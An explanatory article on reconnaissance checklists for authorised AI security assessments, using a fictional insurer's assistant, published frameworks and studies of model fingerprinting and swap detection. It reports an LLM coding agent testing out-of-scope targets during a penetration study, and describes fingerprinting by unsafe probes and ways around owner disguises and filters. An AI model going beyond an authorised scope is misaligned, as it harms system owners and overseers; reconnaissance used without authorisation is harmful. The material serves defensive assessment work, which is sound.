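# Reconnaissance checklists for AI security assessments

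## Reconnaissance in an AI security assessment

An AI security assessment is an authorised examination of how someone could attack an AI system or make it leak data. Reconnaissance is the part in which the assessor finds out which model the system uses, which data and tools the model can reach, and which servers everything runs on. It takes place after the owner and the assessor have agreed on the scope and before anyone tests the defences. A checklist divides this work into items, each with one question about the system and the evidence that would answer it.

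Reconnaissance was part of security assessment before today's AI systems existed. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) describe three ways of assessing security: testing a system; examining its documents, settings and logs; and interviewing the people who run it. Reconnaissance draws on all three. Their guide, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as Special Publication 800-115, divides a penetration test, in which assessors imitate real attackers, into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. *AI security testing*, from OWASP, a foundation that publishes free guides to software security, likewise puts understanding the system straight after setting the scope. During NIST's discovery phase, the assessor gathers information, scans for services, and compares the results with databases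 of known vulnerabilities. The attack phase then loops back to discovery, because each successful break-in tends to expose further machines. An assessor who fills in a checklist on the first day should therefore expect to reopen it.

### One assistant, three layers

A fictional insurer's customer assistant has most of the parts an assessor encounters. When a customer uses the insurer's website to ask about a burst pipe, the assistant searches the insurer's document store for passages on water damage and adds them to the question, a step called retrieval. The store is a vector database in a rented cloud account. It keeps each passage with a list of numbers representing its meaning, so a search can find relevant passages even if they share no words with the question. A small model computes these numbers. The insurer runs that model in its own data centre on an inference server, which is software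 that loads a trained model and answers requests from other programs. The question, the passages and the insurer's standing instructions then go to a much larger model hosted by an outside vendor.

If the customer also asks about an open claim, the large model can request a tool, a function outside the model that the application runs on request. This tool takes a claim number and returns the claim's status. The insurer provides it through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that makes tools and data available to models in a shared standard format. The assistant is a simple agent because the model determines whether to call the tool and, after receiving the result, what to do next.

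| Layer | What it covers | In the insurer's assistant | A typical checklist item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model, with its identity, version and behaviour | The vendor's large model; the small model that computes the numbers for retrieval | Which model and version answers customers? |
| System | Instructions, filters, retrieved documents, memory, tools and permissions | The standing instructions, the policy passages, the claims-lookup tool | Whose claims can the tool return? |
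| Infrastructure | Servers, databases, networks, registries and accounts | The inference server, the vector database, the machine under the MCP server, the account with the vendor | Can anyone outside the insurer's network reach the inference server? |

The layers are better for sorting questions than components, because one component can raise questions in more than one layer. The vector database is software with accounts and a network address, so it belongs to the infrastructure layer, but the passages stored in it belong to the system layer. An MCP server can have ordinary web flaws as well as AI-specific ones, so OWASP advises combining AI tests with conventional application testing. The assessor can also use the layers to decide whom to ask, since there may be nobody who knows the whole system. The vendor knows about the large model, the insurer's developers know about the tools, and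 the operations team knows which machines are running.

### Passive and active work

Scarfone and colleagues distinguish passive from active work by whether the assessor interacts with the target. Passive reconnaissance of the insurer's assistant means reading the vendor's documentation, the insurer's privacy notice, its job advertisements and any code its developers have published. Reading internal diagrams, logs and configuration files is also passive, so an assessor with an insider's access can learn a great deal without interacting with the running system. Active reconnaissance means sending the assistant questions or checking which network services respond.

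Neither passive nor active reconnaissance is enough alone. Passive listening disturbs a network very little, but it takes time and may miss machines that send no traffic during that period. Active discovery is quick and works from a different network, but it adds traffic, sets off alarms and can crash older machines. Reviewing documents establishes that guidance exists, but not that anyone has followed it. Similarly, if the insurer's architecture diagram shows one MCP server, that only tells the assessor what the person who drew it believed.

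Testers do not all use "passive" in NIST's sense. The introduction to version 4 of OWASP's *Testing* guide, now archived, includes using the application in its "passive mode", with a proxy to observe the requests and responses. An ordinary customer question to the assistant is therefore passive in OWASP's usage but active in NIST's. NIST's definition suits an AI assistant better, since even an innocent question may be recorded in the insurer's logs, incur vendor charges and trigger a call to the claims tool. Whichever definition is used, the written agreement should list the permitted actions rather than rely on the label.

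### What each level of access reveals

How much of the system the assessor can see is separate from whether the assessor interacts with it. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access gives partial information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and allows the assessor to train it further. They add "outside-the-box" access for source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-, grey- and white-box access as levels that each include the one before, and keeps outside-the-box access separate.

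Those definitions concern a model, but an insurer that rents its model needs one that fits a deployed system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) provide it in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They wrote for investigators who arrive after an incident, but their running example, a financial firm's assistant with a retrieval store and a transaction tool, is close to the insurer's. They define grey-box access as what the deploying firm typically has: logs, standing instructions, the retrieval store, records of tool calls and the configuration, but not the hosted model's weights or training data. They consider this the most common level of access in practice.

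"Grey-box" has at least two current meanings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to a model's internals, while the 2008 NIST guide used it for a mix of tests with and without source code. If a report mentions only a "grey-box assessment", readers can't tell which meaning applies. For a deployed assistant, the deploying firm's view is the more useful meaning, but the assessor should still list what that view contained.

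Suppose the assistant refuses to discuss another customer's claim. A black-box assessor sees the refusal but cannot tell whether it came from the model, a filter or the claims tool. Casper and colleagues describe a general limit of this kind, in which black-box access hides which subsystems exist and prevents an auditor from studying a filter separately. With grey-box access, the assessor can check the tool's log. White-box access to the large model would let the assessor examine its weights, but only the vendor can grant that. The insurer already has the weights of the small model on the inference server, though perhaps not its training data. Access therefore varies between components in the same assessment, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that their three levels are idealised and that real access is often fragmented.

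Starting with a blind test can still make sense. Scarfone and colleagues note that when the same people test from outside and from inside, the outside test usually comes first, because inside knowledge would give them an advantage that a real attacker lacks. But blind testing takes more effort. According to OWASP's *Map Application Architecture (OTG INFO 010)*, learning an application's architecture can be easy when developers hand over documents or give interviews, but very difficult in a blind test, where the tester starts by assuming a single server and extends the map as evidence contradicts the assumption. Assessors usually have limited time for this, unlike attackers. Since reconnaissance aims at a full inventory, grey-box access seems the better default, with a short black-box pass beforehand if the owner wants to know what an outsider could discover.

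### Authorisation and rules of engagement

Assessors need permission before they begin reconnaissance. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on who may test what, how and when. NIST (2008) describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test starts. An organisation's own policies forbid many penetration testing techniques, and the signed rules authorise the team to carry out the listed activities without asking each time.

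The template in the NIST guide lists the people involved, the schedule, the places and machines the tests will come from, and the permitted and forbidden activities. It lists the systems in scope and has an "exclude list" of systems nobody may test. It also covers how data will be handled, what form the reports will take, and when testing must halt. For instance, if the assessors find a real intruder, they should report it at once and stop work on the affected systems. The test team leader and the organisation's senior management both sign the completed document. The guide recommends involving lawyers in any intrusive test, partly because captured data may include personal information or information that belongs to someone else. For example, an insurer's claims records could easily contain both.

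The insurer cannot authorise testing of everything its assistant depends on. Where part of a system sits on another company's network, Scarfone and colleagues advise that the network's owner usually has to consent in writing too, and they see a similar need where several organisations share a machine. For the insurer, this means getting consent from the vendor of the large model and the company that hosts the vector database. If a provider's published terms already give some consent, the assessor should keep a dated copy and stay within those terms. The information-gathering chapter of OWASP's *Testing* guide includes an item on identifying the points where the application hands over to another that may be out of scope, such as a payment service. In the insurer's assistant, these points include every request to the hosted model.

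The rules are harder to apply during reconnaissance than during later testing, because the assessor's job is to find components that could not all be listed in advance. The agreement therefore needs a procedure for a server that nobody mentioned. A sensible one is to record the server, leave it alone, and ask the owner's contact person whose it is.

Testers can stray outside an authorised scope even when it is clear. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 participants in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of a network under the same authorised scope, and one member of each pair could use a coding agent built on a large language model (LLM). The group with the agent produced more valid findings and covered more machines, but it also tested out-of-scope targets far more often. The researchers'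 traces show that continued exploration and what the human typed could both change which targets the LLM treated as permissible during a test. The study used a conventional network, not an AI system, but the problem lay in how people and their tools kept to a boundary, so it would probably also arise when the target is an AI assistant. Assessors who work with such agents would benefit from putting the exclude list in the tool's network settings as well as in the contract.

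### Where the checklist comes from, and what AI adds

NIST's guide supplied the phases and the paperwork, while the numbered list of questions draws more on web security. In its information-gathering chapter, OWASP called this work the most critical step of an application security test. The current edition of its guide, the *WSTG* (Web Security Testing Guide), lists ten items. They start with what search engines reveal about the site, then cover matters such as the server software and the application's entry points, and end with a map of the architecture. OWASP recommends citing each test by an identifier that includes the version, so that WSTG-v42-INFO-02 always means the second information-gathering test of version 4.2, even if a later edition renumbers it. Newer resources deal with AI directly, including ATLAS, which MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, describes as a knowledge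 base of adversary tactics and techniques. OWASP cautioned in the older web guide that security testing will never be an exact science with a complete list of issues to test, and this still applies.

AI systems complicate the old method in three ways, and the most basic is that their behaviour varies between runs. A port scan repeated five minutes later usually gives the same result. A language model typically picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers, and OWASP asks testers to report how often a result occurs instead of a single pass or fail. A finding of "not observed" therefore means little without the number of attempts. If the assistant mentions its claims tool in one reply out of ten, and replies are independent of one another, ten attempts will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The assessor needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing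 it at least once.

Components also change without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to provider updates, changes in the contents of retrieval stores, and hidden routing, where a provider sends requests to different models without telling the customer. A finding about the insurer's assistant can therefore become wrong within days, even if nobody at the insurer has changed any code. For black-box work, they advise preserving the transcripts, the times and the version of the vendor's interface. They consider it an open problem to prove which version of a model gave a particular answer. The assessor can record the version that the vendor states, but should mark it as the vendor's claim rather than an observation.

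An assessor can also learn about an AI assistant by talking to it. The assistant receives its instructions and tool descriptions as text, and it may repeat some of that text to anyone who talks to it, much as web applications reveal details through error messages and version numbers. This makes reconnaissance easy, but the evidence is unreliable because a language model can describe a nonexistent tool as fluently as a real one. If the insurer's assistant mentions a payments tool, the assessor has a lead and should record it as an inference until the configuration or logs confirm it.

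## How published frameworks structure the checklist

The ten information-gathering items in OWASP's web guide are meant for websites, so they leave out much that matters in an AI assistant, such as which tools the model can call. For the insurer's assistant, an assessor can draw on four newer documents, three from OWASP and one from MITRE.

OWASP (2025) announced its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, and GenAI is generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The guide divides red teaming into four areas, each with a checklist: the model, its implementation (what developers have built around it), the wider system, and behaviour at runtime. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is a catalogue of numbered tests for the application, model, infrastructure and data. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*,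 dates its version 1.0 to November 2025. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) instead divides an assessment into eight phases, from planning to remediation.

In MITRE ATLAS (2026), tactics are attackers' aims, such as gaining initial access, and techniques are ways of achieving them.

| Document | How it divides the work | Items | Evidence | Place of reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
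| *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, January 2025 | Model, implementation, system, runtime | One checklist per area | Evaluation results, with priorities set by risk | Not a separate area |
| *AI Testing Guide*, November 2025 | Application, model, infrastructure, data | 32 tests | The result of testing for a named problem | Not a separate group of tests |
| *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, October 2026 | Eight phases | Activities within each phase | Reproducible findings and measurable outcomes | Second phase, before attack surface mapping |
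| MITRE ATLAS, version 2026.07 | 16 tactics | Techniques and sub-techniques | A label for how well established each technique is | A tactic of its own, separate from Discovery |

These standards of evidence suit attacks better than inventory facts. A tester can repeat an attack and count the successes, but an assessor has to decide what would be enough to support an inventory claim such as "The assistant has one tool."

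### Layers and counts that do not match

The documents use the same words for different things. The 2025 guide's third area is "system", but OWASP's *Red Teaming*, a web page that summarises the guide, lists it as infrastructure assessment. In the *AI Testing Guide*, the infrastructure group includes tests for plugin boundary violations and capability misuse. For the insurer, those tests concern the claims tool and its permissions, which belong to the system layer. The data group also spans more than one layer. Training data exposure mainly concerns the model, while data minimisation also applies to the claim records that the tool returns.

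An assessor who copies the published labels may therefore file the claims tool under infrastructure in one item and under system in another. It is better to define the layers once, assign each item to one layer, and keep the published test number as a cross-reference, such as AITG-INF-03 for plugin boundaries.

Sources also differ on how many tests the *AI Testing Guide* contains. Its repository has 32: 14 for the application, 7 for the model, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. skills.cat's *OWASP AI Testing*, a secondary page, gives a total of 44, although its ranges include the same 14, 7 and 6. The guide would need 17 data tests to reach 44. An assessor who ran all 32 tests but relied on the higher total would report completing 73% of the guide.

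An assessor can derive reconnaissance items from the guide's infrastructure and data tests by identifying the facts about the system that each test requires. The tests can't serve as items unchanged because they are designed to find problems. Testing for plugin boundary violations requires a list of the plugins and what each is allowed to do. Testing for runtime exfiltration, in which data leaks out of a running system, requires knowing what data the system can reach. Testing for model theft during development requires knowing where the developers keep the weights. For the insurer, this last item applies only to the small retrieval model.

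Working backwards also shows when an item does not apply. For example, the guide has a test for fine-tuning poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data used to train an existing model further. This test may be relevant even to an insurer that rents its main model, because the insurer or a contractor may have fine-tuned the small retrieval model on the insurer's policy documents. Before marking the test "not applicable", the assessor needs evidence of whether anyone has fine-tuned either model, and on what data.

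### Reconnaissance as a phase

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* gives reconnaissance more prominence than the other two OWASP documents do. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft on July 1 and said it was open for public comment. OWASP's page for version 1.0 is dated October 20 and has no call for comments, so the comment period has probably ended, although neither page gives a closing date. The July draft was also called version 1.0, so citations should include the date.

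According to NeuralTrust, the July draft calls its second phase "Reconnaissance & Fingerprinting". In this phase, testers gather information about the target's design, behaviour and defences, for example by inferring the model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. In the third phase, surface mapping, they map every point where someone could reach or influence the system. They also mark the data flows, the guardrails (controls that restrict what goes into or comes out of the model) and the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. They then compare the map with lists of known threats to produce a test plan.

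The insurer's checklist needs both the second and third phases. The second might establish that the assistant has a large model, a document store and a claims tool. The third would add that the customer's question, the policy passages and the tool's reply all enter the same model as text. A passage in the document store could therefore influence what the model does with the claims tool, a risk that a list of components alone would not show. NIST's older guide put comparable work into a single discovery phase, so the manual's split is mostly a matter of presentation, but it helps the assessor remember to record connections as well as components.

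NeuralTrust's fingerprinting example also shows why each checklist item should state the permitted method. Fingerprinting the insurer's assistant would mean sending unsafe requests to a vendor's model, which the rules of engagement would have to allow, and the result would still be an inference. If the insurer can show the assessor which model its application requests, the assessor gets a more precise answer without sending anything, though that answer still depends on the vendor supplying the model it names.

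### Reconnaissance and Discovery in ATLAS

MITRE divides information gathering into two tactics, based on whether the attacker has already got in. Reconnaissance is gathering information, actively or passively, that can help the adversary choose a target and plan later operations. For example, an outsider might read the insurer's engineering blog to learn which model it uses. Discovery takes place after a compromise, when the adversary learns about the system and the internal network and works out what is reachable from the point of entry. An intruder who has taken over the machine running the MCP server might then look for the vector database.

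This can confuse anyone who also uses the NIST guide, where "discovery" is the phase before the attack. The word has nearly opposite meanings in the two documents, so a report should name the document whenever it uses the term.

Authorised assessors often receive information that an attacker might learn only after a compromise, such as the insurer's list of tools. The checklist item should record that the insurer supplied the list. Otherwise, a reader may conclude that any outsider could have found it.

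The distinction is less clear for a public assistant. MITRE counts indirect use of a model through a product as a form of model access, so any visitor to the insurer's website has some access without having broken into anything. If a visitor asks the assistant which tools it has and gets a correct answer, the visitor has learned about the system's internals, but it is unclear from the two definitions which tactic this is. For the checklist, recording what access the assessor had at the time matters more than classifying the tactic.

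ATLAS also changes over time. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for version 5.0.0 of the data (October 2025). Version 2026.07 has 16 tactics because MITRE added Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one component to others. Cross-references to ATLAS should therefore include the version, as should references to OWASP's test numbers.

### What the maturity labels mean

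Version 5.0.0 introduced a maturity label for the evidence behind each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The label does not show whether the technique would work on the insurer's assistant, how often attackers use it, or how good the assessor's own evidence is.

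A technique and its sub-techniques can have different labels. MITRE labels the technique of searching open technical databases Demonstrated, and gives the same label to the sub-technique of searching preprint repositories, where researchers post papers before peer review. It labels the sub-technique of searching technical blogs only Feasible, but notes that blogs often contain more practical detail than papers or preprints, including the underlying technologies an organisation uses, which an assessor of the insurer's assistant wants to know.

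MITRE's post *Secure AI v2 Release* (May 2026) describes a new filter that lets users sort ATLAS techniques by maturity. The filter suits a defender with limited time, but it could harm reconnaissance, because an assessor who kept only Demonstrated and Realized techniques would search preprints and ignore blogs. Victims rarely find out that an attacker has read a blog, so such reading seldom appears in incident reports and may get a low maturity label. By contrast, MITRE labels the acquisition of public AI artifacts, such as datasets and model files, as Realized, and notes that a victim who hosts these files may get some information about who accessed them. The labels may therefore partly reflect how visible a technique is. An assessor should use them to decide which attacks to test first, and keep passive items that take little effort in the checklist whatever their label.

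### How much the agreement is worth

The documents broadly agree that an assessor should understand the system before attacking it. The manual and OWASP's separate guidance on AI security testing both put reconnaissance before exploitation.

Many practitioners support this advice. OWASP (2026) reported more than 30,000 members in its generative AI security community. MITRE thanked 16 organisations, including five banks, a hospital company and several security firms, for contributing to its latest phase of work on ATLAS. People who run and defend real systems have presumably noticed when a step was useless, so their agreement is a reasonable basis for a first checklist.

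But the four documents are not independent. Three come from the same foundation, and NeuralTrust reports that the manual ties its method to ATLAS, two OWASP risk lists and a NIST framework. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS. These links make it easier to move between documents, but they also spread the same categories and any gaps in them. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. NeuralTrust sells security products for AI systems, and the manual's appendix features one of its attack techniques.

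More importantly, agreement cannot show that assessors who follow a framework find more than those who don't. Experienced testers might find just as much without one, or a checklist might draw attention away from an unusual component it omits. To find out, researchers would have to give comparable testers the same system, with a known set of components, and let only some of them use the checklist.

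### Four kinds of evidence

The OWASP documents and ATLAS help an assessor choose questions, but they are less useful for deciding when an inventory question has an adequate answer. Tencent, the Chinese technology company behind the AI-Infra-Guard scanner, addressed this in June 2026 by arguing that different layers of an AI system need different kinds of evidence: signature, semantic, behavioural or statistical. The insurer's assistant has examples of all four.

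| Kind of evidence | What the assessor examines | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | An exact match with a known pattern | The inference server reports a version number that matches a known release | An administrator may have hidden or changed the number |
| Semantic | The meaning of text or code | The claims tool's code lists the data it returns | The code may differ from the version in use |
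| Behavioural | What the system does when someone uses it | The tool's log shows what it returned for a test claim | The test may have missed an unusual case |
| Statistical | A pattern across many attempts | The assistant calls the tool in eight out of ten runs of the same question | There may be too few attempts, or the model may change partway through |

The argument is persuasive as a warning against a single standard of proof. Accepting only exact matches would leave most questions about the model's behaviour unanswered, and always accepting one observation would let an assessor record a chance reply from the assistant as fact.

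The division into layers works less well as a rule that gives each layer one kind of evidence. For example, which parts of a customer's claim record the claims tool passes to the large model is a system-layer question, but reading the tool's code may not be enough to answer it. The code in an insurer's repository might return only the claim's status and date. If the assessor then asked about two invented claims from test accounts, the log could show only those fields for an open claim but also include the customer's home address for a reopened one.

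The assessor can explain the difference by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. The hash of the running program doesn't match the hash of the program built from the repository, because the operations team never installed the latest update. The assessor read the code correctly, but it was the wrong version. Logs alone would not have been enough either, because they contained the address but not what the tool returns for kinds of claims the assessor had not tried. A complete answer needs the code of the running version (semantic evidence) and a log from actual use (behavioural evidence). The hash is signature evidence that connects the two.

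Statistical evidence would add little here because the tool is ordinary software that returns the same fields whenever it receives the same claim under the same conditions. The assessor would learn more from trying a different kind of claim than from repeating the question 20 times. The large model's replies do vary, so the assessor would need 59 replies without the home address to be 95% confident that the model repeats it in fewer than 5% of its replies. The calculation is the same as for mentions of the claims tool.

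It therefore seems better to choose evidence by question than by layer. The assessor uses the layer to decide which kind of evidence to start with, then asks how that evidence could be wrong and what else would reveal the error.

### One item, field by field

A checklist item needs room for all this. The example below is for the insurer's claims tool, when the assessor has seen the logs but not yet obtained the running version's code.

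| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SYS-04, checklist version 1.2; related test AITG-INF-03 |
| Question | Which fields of a claim record does the claims tool pass to the large model? |
| Layer | System |
| Permitted method | Read the code, settings and logs; ask ordinary questions about invented claims from two test accounts |
| Sufficient evidence | Code that matches the running version, plus logs for an open and a reopened claim that agree with it |
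| Status | Attempted without sufficient evidence |
| Basis | Status and date: observed directly in the logs. Home address for reopened claims: observed directly in one log entry. "No other fields": stated by the developers |
| Owner | Head of the claims software team |
| Date | Logs read on November 12, 2026 |

The question should concern one fact that two assessors could both check, such as "Which fields does the claims tool pass?" "Is the claims tool secure?" would mix the inventory with a judgement about defences, and the assessors could answer it differently after seeing the same evidence.

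The permitted method comes from the rules of engagement. Here it excludes real customers' claims, so the assessor doesn't collect personal data just to find out what the tool can return. A second assessor can also follow it to repeat the work without asking for new permission.

Before starting, the assessor should write down what would count as sufficient evidence. Otherwise, a tired assessor may lower the standard and accept whatever has turned up. In this case, the developers' description agreed with the code in the repository, but both were wrong about the running tool. An assessor without a standard could easily have taken that agreement as sufficient and stopped checking.

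Status describes how far work on the item has progressed and has four possible values. "Answered" means the evidence meets the standard, whether or not the answer is reassuring. "Attempted without sufficient evidence" means the assessor tried but the evidence did not meet the standard, as here. "Not tested" means nobody tried, perhaps because the vendor refused permission or time ran out. "Not applicable" means the question does not arise in this system, and the entry should give the reason.

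The basis describes how the assessor knows a finding. The assessor may have observed it directly, inferred it from indirect signs, or taken it from the owner or a document. One item can contain findings with different bases. In the entry above, the assessor observed two findings directly and took the third from the developers. The basis is separate from the kind of evidence. If the assistant tells a customer that it can see home addresses, the assessor has observed that statement directly but has only inferred that the assistant has access to the addresses.

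The owner is the person responsible for the component, who can correct a mistake or arrange a fix. For an item about the large model, that might be the insurer's contract manager, since nobody at the insurer can change the model. The date should be the day the assessor gathered the evidence, because the report may come weeks later and the component may have changed by then.

### What a yes/no box loses

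Many checklists would reduce this item to a yes-or-no question, "Does the claims tool pass on home addresses?" The assessor would tick "no" after talking to the developers and reading the repository, then change the answer to "yes" after reading the logs. Someone who saw only the final checklist would not know that the developers had been mistaken, that the running program was out of date, or that the address had appeared only for a reopened claim. The outdated program may be the most useful of these facts, since the same team may have missed updates elsewhere.

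A "no" is especially ambiguous. It can mean that good evidence ruled the access out, that the assessor looked and could not tell, that nobody looked, or that the assistant has no claims tool. In the first case the insurer can move on, but in the next two it still has an unanswered question about its customers' addresses. Even for a question with a yes-or-no answer, the box distinguishes only two situations, while the fuller record distinguishes at least nine (yes or no on any of three bases, plus the three statuses other than "answered").

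The extra fields take time to fill in, and a checklist with hundreds of items could become unmanageable. To save effort, an assessor can fill in the identifier, question, layer, method and standard of evidence once, when writing the checklist, and reuse them for similar systems. Only the status, basis, owner and date need a new entry for each assessment. When the operations team installs the missing update, the insurer can see that the evidence for SYS-04 came from the old version and reopen only that item.

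## Model findings: experiments on identifying a hidden model

Only the vendor can inspect the large model itself, so the assessor has to decide what to learn about it from records and what to test from outside. In experiments, the accuracy of outside testing ranged from about 95% down to little better than guessing, depending on the conditions.

### What to establish about each model

The checklist needs nine items for each model, so the insurer's assistant requires two sets of answers.

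| Item | Question | Best evidence | Do the owner's records beat probing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Which company runs the model? | Contract, invoices, the address that receives the requests | Yes |
| Family | Which line of models does it belong to? | Configuration, request logs | Yes |
| Version | Which release answers customers? | The version named in each request and reply | Yes, but a hosted version's name is the vendor's claim |
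| Fine-tuning | Has anyone trained it further, and on what data? | Training records, file hashes | Yes |
| Input types | Does it accept images, audio or files as well as text? | Documentation and settings, then a harmless test file | Partly, because the application may block a type that the model accepts |
| Context limit | How much text can it take in at once? | Documentation and settings, then a long test document | Partly, because the application may cut text off earlier |
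| Routing | Can different requests go to different models? | The insurer's settings, the vendor's written answer | Yes for the insurer's own routing; the vendor's is hard to check either way |
| Update policy | Who can change the model, and with how much notice? | Contract, change notices | Yes; probing can detect a change but not a policy |
| Normal behaviour | How does it usually answer ordinary questions? | Dated samples of repeated questions | No |

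Records are especially strong evidence about the small retrieval model because the insurer holds the file. If its hash matches the one the developer published, the two files are identical, which no number of questions to the model could establish. A different hash is less informative, since someone may have fine-tuned the model or only converted it to another format.

Probing is still useful when the owner doesn't know which model the assistant uses, for instance because the contractor who built it has left. Probing can also reveal errors in the owner's records.

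### Naming a hidden model

Fingerprinting a model means identifying it from its responses. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) looked for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers consistently, even when its standing instructions change. Their tool sends eight questions to an application and gives the replies to a small classifier, which picks a model from a list. They tested it on 42 models in simulated applications, using standing instructions and other settings that were not in the classifier's training data. It identified the right model 95% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three.

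Those figures apply only if the hidden model is one of the 42. For other models, Pasquini and colleagues built a second version, which stores a signature for each known model and reports the nearest one. It was right 91% of the time for models used in its training, and 81% for models left out of training but with signatures in the database. If the database has no signature for the hidden model, the nearest match is always wrong. A separate classifier for detecting such cases was right 82% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. An assessor who fingerprints a newly released model could therefore easily get a confident but wrong identification.

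Related models are also hard to tell apart. The 42-model classifier did worst on one of Meta's Llama models, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with other companies' fine-tuned versions of it. Fine-tuning can hide a model's origin. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) re-ran LLMmap on 22 models derived from others, and the tool ranked the right parent first in only 5 cases and in the top three in 11. If the contractor had fine-tuned an open model for the insurer, fingerprinting might well miss the parent model, but it would be listed in the training records.

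Pasquini and colleagues simulated an owner who disguises the model by watching for two kinds of revealing reply and replacing them with either a fixed refusal or another model's answer. This cut identification accuracy by more than half, but accuracy recovered when the researchers switched to other kinds of question. Even 30 everyday requests chosen at random could reach about 90%. A disguise therefore doesn't reliably hide the model, but it does make a failed fingerprint hard to interpret. An authorised assessor can ask the owner whether the application uses one.

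LLMmap, the original tool, did less well in newer experiments. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, took 27 candidate models and used 12 of them in turn as the hidden model, under 18 sets of standing instructions. Many of the instructions were long, like those of real services. LLMmap ranked the right model first in 36.6% of cases. The researchers' own method, also called AdaptPrint, did so in 80.6%, using three opening questions and a follow-up to each. It writes ordinary questions about the service's subject, then looks for the candidate whose answers and continuations most resemble the service's replies. When the researchers cut the list to 12 candidates and gave LLMmap reference samples made under the other standing instructions, LLMmap's score rose to 57.4%, against 87.0% for AdaptPrint.

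Li and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing best, so the exact gap deserves some caution. But one tool's fall from 95% to 37% is too large to dismiss and suggests that a published accuracy figure reflects the models and settings tested more than the tool. AdaptPrint has weaknesses too. It missed one wordy model in at least half of its cases because its similarity measure penalised long replies, and none of the 27 candidates came from Anthropic, a likely vendor for a company like the insurer.

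Filters make the fixed questions even harder to use. Li and colleagues checked LLMmap's eight questions against an off-topic filter for each of the 18 services, and the filter rejected 133 of the 144 question-service combinations, compared with 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions. Attack-detection filters also stopped three or four of LLMmap's eight, so an assessor who sent them to the insurer's assistant might trigger alerts and learn little.

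Another approach compares how models split text into pieces called tokens, using the token counts that many services report for each request. Two models that split text in the same way should give matching counts, apart from a fixed difference for hidden instructions. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this on 24 pairs of services, with 30 texts and three repeats per pair. The method perfectly separated related from unrelated models on the 12 pairs used to set the threshold. Of the 12 pairs held back for testing, only six gave usable data, because services limited the number of requests, refused them or left out the counts. Among these, the method missed two of the four related pairs. It got both unrelated pairs right, but with only two cases, the true rate for unrelated pairs could be anywhere from 34% to 100%.

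Chen recorded the other six pairs as uninformative instead of counting them as "different". Likewise, if a fingerprint is blocked or empty, an assessor should mark the item "attempted without sufficient evidence".

### Checking whether the promised model answers

The insurer already knows which model it pays for, so it only needs to check whether the replies look like that model's, which is easier than identifying an unknown model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a statistical comparison. The auditor collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then calculates whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

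With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model to save money or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It had a better than even chance of detecting light fine-tuning. It always detected a swap between two of 13 models, except within the Llama family, where the chance of detection could fall to about 75%. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts requests for a particular model, at a cost of less than a dollar each. In summer 2024, 11 of them gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

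The weakness for the insurer is the need for a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but the vendor's model exists only on the vendor's machines. The insurer can catch a dishonest reseller by comparing the reseller's service with the vendor's, but has no independent copy to check the vendor against.

A provider can also make detection harder by serving a compressed version of a model or by swapping models on only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, and accuracy stayed near 50%, the same as guessing. They then simulated a provider that sends 20% of requests to the compressed version. Model equality testing detected this about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) also treats a small share of swapped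 requests as the hard case, and as the commercially important one, because the provider saves money while most replies stay genuine.

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider. They saw more promise in trusted execution environments, a hardware feature that lets a provider prove which code and weights are running. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced their server's text output by less than 3%. An assessor can get this proof only if the provider offers it, so the assessor should ask about it before spending days on fingerprinting.

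The largest warning about swapped models comes from a study of unofficial resellers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and it audited three of them between September and December 2025. The tool LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a different model from the one advertised. To check LLMmap, the researchers built six endpoints, three that served the advertised model and three that served a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the samples from the first group and missed 5% of those from the second.

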